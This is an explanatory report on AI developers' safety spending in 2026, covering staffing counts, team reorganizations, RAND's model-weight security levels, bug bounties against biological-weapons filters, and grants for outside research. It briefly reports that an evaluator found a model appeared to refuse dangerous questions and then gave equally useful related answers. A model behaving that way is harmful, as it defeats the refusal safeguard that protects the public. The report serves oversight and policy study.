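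Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow but not how many people it already has, and one advertisement may represent ten openings or one that the company never fills. Author lists on papers identify people who did the work, but they include university collaborators and leave out engineers who build filters and monitoring systems and rarely publish. An outsider can also estimate from a company's research agenda how many people each project needs. This tends to underestimate the staff of a fast-growing company, because papers appear months after the people who wrote them were hired.

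Published research is easier to count than people, and *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used it in January 2026 to compare three developers. The study collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. It used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. Safety's share of research had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind, roughly the reverse of what the companies' reputations would suggest.

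This is weak evidence of a trend in staffing. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* with reader comments adds that the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap. A reader also pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries many of its safety posts. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over the years, that alone could make its measured safety share fall.

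The study's author thought Google DeepMind's figure reflected researchers' time better than the other two, because a paper index is less selective than a company blog. But another reader noted that the company does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models and can publish it freely, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Secrecy about capability research raises safety's share of published work at all three companies, and outsiders can't correct for that.

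### A separate team or safety staff everywhere

How a company organizes its safety staff can change the count even if their work stays the same. Suppose a developer has a safety team of 50. It moves 30 of them into product and research teams, where they still work on safety full time, and asks 200 other engineers to spend a tenth of their time on safety. The safety team now has 20 people, but 50 people still have safety as their main job, 250 have some safety duties, and the hours add up to 70 full-time jobs. A critic could accurately report that the safety team shrank by 60 percent, and the company could accurately report that five times as many people have safety duties.

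OpenAI's reorganizations have produced disputes of this kind. In 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and its AGI readiness team, whose remaining members moved to other departments. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from new models, was losing its second head in less than a year. A spokesperson said several teams now shared the Preparedness team's work. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment group in February 2026.

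*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president in July 2026, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes the new executive as responsible for both organizations. OpenAI's survey answer had named Heidecke as one of two safety leaders, so it was out of date almost as soon as the index appeared.

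The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team. OpenAI disputed this, according to the updated version of *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). According to *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026), the newspaper said that senior members had moved to existing teams to handle areas such as cyber and biological threats. OpenAI's spokesperson said the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts describe specialists working on separate risks, and they differ mainly on whether people who report to the same person but work in different groups are still a team. Neither gives the number of people before and after the change, which would be more informative.

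The main argument for a separate team is independence. Researchers who report to the person launching a model have a reason to judge it leniently, and a safety project without a deadline tends to get lower priority than a product with one. A separate team also gives the board, and anyone else watching, someone to hold responsible. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

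Spreading safety staff through the company puts them where engineers make decisions. Changing how a model is trained is usually easier than repairing it afterwards, but a separate team may learn about a new training method only when the model is finished. Anthropic now wants to assess whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training, according to Mathur. That requires someone to understand the advances while they are being developed, which is hard to do from another department.

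A company can have both specialists inside research teams and a smaller independent group that reviews their work. Whether the reviewers can stop a launch matters more than how the teams are organized. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that judges which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can overrule it. Hiring more safety staff would not change that power, which the Future of Life Institute recommends removing.

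### Hiring and pay

Few experienced safety specialists are available to hire. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 500 full-time people doing non-technical safety work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, at 49 organizations, and estimated that this part of the field grows by about 30 percent a year. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170 percent a year over the 21 months to September 2026. The 500 excludes technical safety researchers, but if their numbers grow at a similar rate, developers growing as fast as Anthropic can't all keep the same share of their staff in safety by hiring existing specialists. They have to train newcomers, including through fellowships, or move their own engineers into safety work, as Anthropic has done.

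The supply of qualified people also depends on who counts as qualified. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI companies should draw on safety expertise from other industries. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him as saying that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Mowshowitz didn't know of any such hires at Anthropic or Google either. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, said the core of the criticism was correct.

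Engineers from aviation or nuclear power could help a great deal with testing, reviews and backup systems, where methods exist that AI companies haven't adopted. They would help less with alignment. Robinson himself says that alignment is a scientific problem nobody yet knows how to solve, and that it isn't held back by a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, doubling the number of alignment researchers could produce much less than twice the progress.

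Pay is another obstacle, since many safety researchers have skills that a capability team would also pay for. Public figures don't show whether the two groups earn the same. Anthropic's filing valued its staff's outstanding stock options at $98.2 billion on June 30, 2026, after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them. Split evenly among 5,300 employees, that would be about $18.5 million each, and a charity or university can't match even a small part of it. IBTimes UK notes that the filing doesn't disclose enough to show how much each person holds, but the real distribution must be very uneven, and former employees may hold some of the options.

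The same options give staff who are unhappy with a company's safety practices a large financial incentive to stay. About $48 billion of the total was in options that holders could not yet exercise, and people who resign usually lose those. The effect may weaken now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Some eligible holders could sell up to 10 percent of their covered shares from the first day of trading and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. An early employee who has sold that much may no longer need the money from the rest.

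A good safety reputation can partly make up for lower pay, or attract people whom money alone would not. Dario Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies also fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys.

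### Departures in 2026

Several people left safety roles in 2026 with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, quit in February and said that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill people on a massive scale by the end of the decade, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic fordert langsamere KI-Entwicklung* (2026). Heidecke, Achiam and ethics chief Chloe Bakalar had left OpenAI by August. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers the week Robinson resigned.

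The companies' replies have mostly been about policy. After Coxon left, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models. In these replies, neither company said whether it had replaced the people who left.

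The losses are small in number. Robinson and the three researchers would be 2 percent of the roughly 200 safety staff that Glass.ai found at OpenAI. A company that hires thousands of people a year can fill four positions, but experience is harder to replace. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules for catastrophic risks, so he knew the reasons for earlier decisions. A new hire would need years to learn as much, and by then the models would be very different.

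Not every departure reduces the total amount of safety work. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Six months later he moved to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Obsolete reports that Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, joined the same startup. A count limited to the largest developers would include both as losses, even if they continued to work on safety at the startup.

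## What companies spend on securing their models

Some of the engineers Anthropic reassigned in 2026 went into security work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described the security they are building but have given few figures. Good protection requires guards, separate machines, a large security team, and researchers who accept working more slowly, and these requirements are the best guide to the cost.

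### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a developer can lose in a single theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough chips to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The stolen copy also runs without the owner's monitoring or filters. Developers that publish their weights don't need to protect them from theft, since anyone can already download them.

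Training methods are harder to secure than model weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a copy leaving the building is large enough to notice, but an engineer can memorize a training technique. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how, compared with 38 for weights in the earlier report. The know-how exists in code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

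Developers also hold the conversations, documents and code that customers send them. Protecting customer data is a familiar but unsolved problem for any company. RAND cites the breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers used the chain's heating and cooling system to reach the financial information of 110 million customers.

Possible thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services, with very different resources. RAND cites an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's investment in cyber operations, and the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to such operations in 2020. A state can also reuse its tools against many victims, so a break-in that would be extremely expensive for anyone else may cost it very little extra.

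### Five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and sorted protective measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to protect against a stronger class of attacker and includes all the measures in the levels below it. The lists are rough benchmarks, not a standard a company can formally pass.

| Level and attacker | People | Hardware and software | Lost convenience |
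|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | A security team that may be one person | Commercial cloud services and security products | Multifactor sign-in, screens that lock quickly |
| SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets | Qualified staff on call at all hours, outside testers | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers | No personal use of work devices, prompt security updates |
| SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger | Dedicated machines for weights, in guarded or locked data centers | No direct reading of weights, security reviews before sensitive work |
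| SL4: standard operations by leading state hackers | About 100 people or more, at least ten with experience of state-level attackers | Physically separate storage, with connections too slow to copy the weights quickly | No phones near the machines, a day's wait for changes to the software that controls access |
| SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards, bodyguards for senior staff, specialists who search for unknown flaws | A network cut off from the outside world, or tamperproof devices that nobody had yet developed | Nobody works on the system alone, and security rules hold even during an outage |

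SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of standard products and good security habits, applied consistently. RAND advises companies at these levels against building their own security tools, because such tools are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

At SL3, researchers can't open the weights like an ordinary file, which rules out some popular software for debugging models and studying what happens inside them. One alternative is to let approved researchers run any code they like on a protected server but limit how much data they can take out, for example to 1 gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model, but fifty people working together would need only 20 months, or less if a compressed or partial copy were good enough. The company therefore also has to limit the number of accounts.

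At SL4, a developer no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements, which would be a serious obstacle for developers that rent most of their chips. The security team also needs the power to veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

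In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out the first revision of a standard for data centers, which aims to preserve as much productivity as possible.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the more expensive levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would reduce productivity the most. A developer that hesitates to pay for SL4 can therefore cite experts who support its position, though AI has made attackers more capable since those interviews.

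### Which levels developers have reached

Neither Anthropic, in its October 2026 safety roadmap, nor OpenAI, in its August account of its new controls, claims to meet a RAND security level. Anthropic uses its own label, ASL-3. It described ASL-3 in the May 2025 version of its scaling policy, which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risks, as strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organizations and corporate spies. Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company, so ASL-3 is well short of SL4.

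ASL-3 is also weaker than SL3 against insiders. SL3 covers disgruntled employees, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened this exclusion in the May 2025 revision, having previously excluded explicitly only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The exclusion probably makes ASL-3 much cheaper, since controls on trusted researchers are some of the most disruptive on RAND's list. Anthropic's controls may go further than the standard requires. Its plans from 2024 included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, and fake weights to catch intruders.

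*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most developers at SL2 to SL3. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, a practice that would not meet even SL2. Neither assessment gives a date, and Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls considerably in 2026.

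### Security teams and bug bounties

The clearest staffing figure from a developer is for planned rather than actual staff. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 265 to 530 of the 5,300 people it employed in September 2026. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, so it may no longer plan for that range.

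The outside count from March 2026 gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic had reached the range by then. Glass.ai found 119 people there in safety roles, including security, while 5 percent of around 3,000 employees would be 150 in security alone. Either Anthropic had fewer security staff than it had expected to need, or the count missed many of them. Anthropic complained that the count was too low, which fits the second explanation.

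RAND's team sizes are recommendations, and rapid hiring has made the one for SL4 obsolete. RAND suggests 5 percent of employees for SL3 and 100 people for SL4, so at a company with more than 2,000 employees, the SL3 team would be larger than the SL4 team. A company of Anthropic's size would need 265 people for SL3.

Anthropic could afford even a security team of 530, which would cost $265 million a year at an assumed $500,000 per person. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months. Slower research could be a bigger expense. If half of Anthropic's employees were technical and new controls made them 10 percent less productive, the company would lose the work of 265 people, equal to a security team at the low end of the range.

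RAND's list for SL2 also includes bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic ran several between April and September 2026 to test the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't give the sums paid, but it compares the results with those of an automated testing system. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

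This measured result suggests that computing power could replace some bounty payments. It provides little evidence about theft, because the participants were looking for ways around the filters, not trying to copy the weights.

### Anthropic's clusters, fixes and software

According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its training methods. The cost is not public. This work, along with work on alignment, contributed to the six-week delay of Anthropic's next model.

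Anthropic has also tried to measure how much strict security slows its staff down. According to its roadmap, it built prototype environments with extreme restrictions and ran its workloads in them. The roadmap doesn't include the results. The prototypes mostly left out physical security, so the tests probably underestimate the full slowdown.

In May, Anthropic moved this experiment's deadline from May 15 to September 30 to free people for more immediate security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was more optimistic, at least about running finished models, and planned to move some of the systems that do this into isolated environments in the near future. It also added goals for physical security because it is now building its own data centers. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the wider improvements on its list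 by July 2027.

Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems but hasn't said how much work this took. If each fix took an hour, the total would be about 10 years of one engineer's working time. If each took a day, it would be about 80 years. AI tools may have done much of the work, in which case part of the cost would be for computing power instead of salaries.

Mathur also reports that Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. Attackers can tamper with outside components or exploit their flaws. RAND cites an industry report that found a known high-risk flaw in 48 percent of open-source codebases. RAND thought popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict SL4 review, and that securing or replacing it would take a great deal of work.

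AI that writes code has made replacing software much cheaper than it looked in 2024. But new software has flaws too, and Anthropic will have to find them without the many outside users who test and repair a popular open-source program. The cost of years of maintenance may therefore offset the savings on writing the code.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research systems

OpenAI says that tightening its research environments after the Hugging Face incident came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but its August 2026 account describes the delays. The company first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

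The new systems separate risky jobs more strictly from each other and from the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights for employees and programs, and began automating simulated attacks on its own defenses. The extra computing power for monitoring is in addition to this engineering work.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of jobs involving its Astra model were waiting for systems that met the new standard. Safety and alignment jobs had priority for those systems, so the shortage presumably delayed capability research more.

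Multiplying the number of OpenAI's chips by two weeks would overstate the computing power lost to the pause, because OpenAI could use many of them for other work in the meantime. The delay was also only partly due to security, since OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned before starting the largest run.

### Why security gets money more easily

RAND notes that developers have always had a commercial reason to secure their models. A competitor that steals the weights gets the benefit of an expensive training run for almost nothing and can use it to catch up with the owner or undercut it. The owner bears that loss, so a security chief can justify a budget on financial grounds. Research into whether models deceive people is harder to justify this way, because much of the harm it might prevent would fall on people outside the company.

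But the commercial argument for security is much weaker when the thief isn't a competitor, because the developer keeps its own copy of the model and its customers. If terrorists used a stolen model to plan an attack, or an intelligence service used one in secret, the developer might lose few sales while the public suffered enormous harm. The developer might not find out about the theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

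The higher security levels also start to hurt the business by slowing research, blocking products and lengthening outages. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore stop spending before reaching the level that would be best for the public. This is consistent with the rough estimate that most developers are at SL2 to SL3, although technical difficulty could also explain why they haven't reached SL5.

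Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for all frontier developers whose models could replace scarce weapons experts or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic won't commit unconditionally to following this recommendation on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused to put protections in place while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

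In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. There is a good case for publicly funding part of such an effort, since the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model and governments have expertise that companies lack. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also favors a public-private partnership, but warns that government involvement has its own risks.

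## Company funding for outside research and new researchers

AI companies also pay universities, nonprofits and independent researchers to work on safety. The largest pledge, from the foundation that controls OpenAI, is for $25 billion and has no deadline. Safety researchers have so far received much smaller grants, from about $1,000 in credits to a few million dollars.

### Pledges and payments

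Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several charities and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Together they put in more than $10 million. The fund announced its first grants in 2024, and by December 2025 it had paid a second group of 11 organizations more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

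The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year, about 130 times the $7.6 million it granted in 2024. At least a quarter of the 2024 money went to AI safety: $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley.

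Safety's share of the new money is unclear, because the $1 billion also has to cover disease research, jobs and community programs. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. By June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for the program, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. One of the program's grants gives $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, for an early warning system for disease outbreaks. Only the model safety part resembles the safety research that developers do themselves. In August the foundation was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" to build that part, according to its job posting *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

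OpenAI committed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched this fund for alignment research in July 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, but the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a separate amount only for OpenAI. The first round awarded about £27 million to 60 projects. The institute said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but later announced on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

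OpenAI's smaller grants show how loosely companies use the word "safety" for outside research. In August it offered 14 policy projects a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). Yonsei will use AI to study how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government, which may be worth doing but won't make AI systems safer.

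Credits are also cheaper to give than cash, since a developer usually charges more for its models than they cost to run. Anthropic and OpenAI have standing programs that typically give a researcher $1,000 or less in credits, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, but it cites a third-party website for that figure rather than the company.

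### How a grant runs

For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute publishes its research priorities, and researchers send in short proposals with a rough budget. More than 800 applied in the first round. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its researchers helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

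The average award was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the same rate would have cost around £18 million. Some were presumably rejected for quality, but OpenAI says its contribution pays for more projects that had already passed review, which suggests that a lack of money also kept some from being funded.

A winning applicant's university or other host organization signs a funding agreement with milestones and a payment schedule. Monitoring typically includes monthly calls with the UK AI Security Institute. Nonprofits and universities receive grants, while for-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Researchers' right to publish can depend on which funder supports their project.

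A company that runs its own program can keep much more control. The startup Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with published weights, and picks the winners in its "sole discretion". Its *SAFETY RESEARCH GRANT PROGRAM TERMS & CONDITIONS* (2026) require researchers to get written approval before publishing work that uses the company's materials or mentions the company. Because the credits are for the company's own service, this requirement would cover nearly all the work they fund. Researchers keep ownership of their work, but the company gets a permanent license to use it, including for training its models.

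Outside researchers usually get access to unreleased models through evaluation agreements instead of grants. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organizations can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers can, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

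| Program | Who sets the topic | Who chooses the recipients | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, first round | The fund: new ways to evaluate frontier models | The fund, by invitation | Research on released models only | The fund makes results public |
| Alignment Project | Researchers, guided by the institute's priorities | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Cloud computing and model credits | Rules vary by project and funder |
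| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Researchers, with suggestions from the company | The company | Up to $50,000 in credits, with support for up to six months | The company must approve work that uses its materials |
| OpenAI's evaluation agreements | OpenAI and each evaluator | OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, code and training data | Evaluators publish, but OpenAI can request redactions |

### Fellowships and where the fellows go

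Companies also pay to train people who are new to safety research. The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing power and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and can work at Constellation, a nonprofit research center in Berkeley. Each fellow has to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

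Anthropic runs a similar four-month program. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor researchers at MATS, a separate training program for people entering the field. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes Google student and fellowship programs that include some safety work among many other topics. Counting all their places would therefore overstate the number of new safety researchers.

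OpenAI's earlier Superalignment Fellowship gives an idea of the cost. It offered graduate students $150,000 each, half as a stipend and half for computing power and research. At that price, 40 places would cost $6 million, plus the mentors' time. If the sponsor then hired 20 of the fellows, the program would have supplied the rest of the field with 20 researchers at $300,000 each. The sponsor would also have had months to assess its 20 recruits before offering them jobs.

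The main objection to company fellowships is that developers can end up hiring the people that universities, governments and independent evaluators need. Developers can pay more than these employers. The OpenAI Foundation advertised a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000 for its model safety grantmaker, which is high for a nonprofit but small compared with the value of the stock options that Anthropic's staff hold.

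A fellow who joins a developer may still spend a career on safety, and people also move from developers to government. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The objection is therefore fairly weak for alignment research, which people can do inside or outside a company. It is much stronger for auditing, because an OpenAI employee can't be an independent auditor of OpenAI. A fellow who hopes for a job at the sponsor also has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

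### Company grants beside other money

Governments and charities support the same researchers. The UK government made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The government also started a £5 million fund for research on AI security threats, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, gave to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, but neither fund's announcements show how much came from charities.

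The table converts pounds at the rate implied by OpenAI's grant, about $1.34 to the pound.

| Money | Amount | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and charities: AI Safety Fund, second round | More than $5 million | Paid by December 2025 |
| OpenAI: Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Committed February 2026 |
| Governments, charities and other companies: rest of the Alignment Project | About $29 million | Awarded in the first round, announced February 2026 |
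| OpenAI Foundation: AI resilience, including biosecurity and cybersecurity | More than $130 million | Being finalized June 2026 |
| UK government: 20 infrastructure and public systems grants | At most $5.4 million | Awarded by mid-2025 |
| UK government: security Challenge Fund | About $6.7 million | Announced by mid-2025 |
| Anthropic: its own safety compute | About $320 million, if R&D took 60 percent of its compute | First half of 2026, a rough illustration |
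| Anthropic: all computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Spent in the first half of 2026 |

Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure. The first round of the Alignment Project, which supports 60 teams, would pay for less than 18 hours of that. The comparison understates what the grants can achieve, because theoretical research needs few chips. But it shows that a developer could multiply the money for outside research without noticeably slowing its own work.

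### Can company-funded researchers be independent?

Researchers who hope for another grant from a company have a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks for favorable results. This conflict of interest is greatest for organizations that evaluate their funders' models. In 2025, the AI Safety Fund gave money to Apollo Research and SecureBio, which both evaluate models made by companies that back the fund.

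SecureBio said in *Building a three day early warning* that the OpenAI Foundation's grant would not influence its statements about any company's models. Some evidence supports this, since SecureBio's evaluation team published serious concerns about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while the grant was pending. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that was just as useful. Later reports could still be more lenient. Developers also usually pay for such evaluations, so a financial link would exist even without the grant.

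Pooling money from several companies makes each recipient less dependent on any one of them, but it works less well when the companies share an interest, such as avoiding evidence that would lead to stricter rules. The AI Safety Fund has also lost part of its separation from its donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes how the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum, which is the companies' own industry body, now runs the fund that pays for testing their models.

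Outside selection panels offer better protection. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence how the Alignment Project chose projects. The timing supports this, since the UK AI Security Institute already had a pool of reviewed proposals when OpenAI joined. But a panel can't remove every source of pressure. The institute relies on developers for early access to their models, so it has its own reason to stay on good terms with them.

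Unrestricted grants let recipients decide how to use the money. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million on these terms to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). But those nonprofits provide local services, arts and journalism, and few are likely to publish research on whether OpenAI's models are safe. An evaluator with an unrestricted grant could choose its own questions but would still want the grant renewed.

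Written publication rights deal with the problem more directly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), OpenAI pledged the money in November 2026 for research on AI and children, under terms that let the research teams control their conclusions and publish negative results. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it less freedom in exchange for much deeper access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That seems a reasonable bargain, provided Apollo explains what is missing.

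### How the AI Safety Index judges outside support

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index has an indicator called "Supporting External Safety Research", which covers mentoring, funding and deep access to models. It is one of four indicators in the existential safety category. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and graded only the category as a whole, so no company has a separate grade for outside support. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for the category, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

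The Future of Life Institute found mentoring and funding only at the top three companies. It found no support at xAI, and at Meta it found only pre-release model access for outside evaluators. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no mentoring or grant programs, but they publish model weights, which lets outsiders study the models without asking permission. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training, which could be far more useful than $1,000 in credits to a researcher studying how models work inside.

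The evidence given to the reviewers left out Anthropic's contributions to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. It also left out OpenAI's new fellowship, which had opened for applications two months before the June cutoff. The indicator's definition doesn't mention publication rights, so a grant that required the company's approval before publication could earn as much credit as one that didn't.

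## How much it pays a company to spend, and how much would be best

Whether AI developers should give more to outside researchers, or spend more on safety themselves, depends on what another dollar achieves and who benefits. A simple model from the economics of security gives an idea of how far the best budget for a company can fall below the best budget for the public.

### What a company would spend to protect itself

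The standard model of security budgets comes from two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company that spends nothing on security has a probability *v* of suffering a breach, which would cost it *L*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In a simple version, the remaining probability is

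*v* / (α*z* + 1)

where α measures how effective the spending is. The company wants the lowest total of security spending and expected loss:

*z* + *vL* / (α*z* + 1)

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when α*vL* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1, so the best budget is

*z*\* = (√(α*vL*) − 1) / α

Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of having a model's weights stolen, and the theft would cost the developer $1 billion. If α is one ten-millionth per dollar, the first $10 million of spending halves the risk. Then α*vL* is 10, and the best budget is about $21.6 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 3.2 percent.

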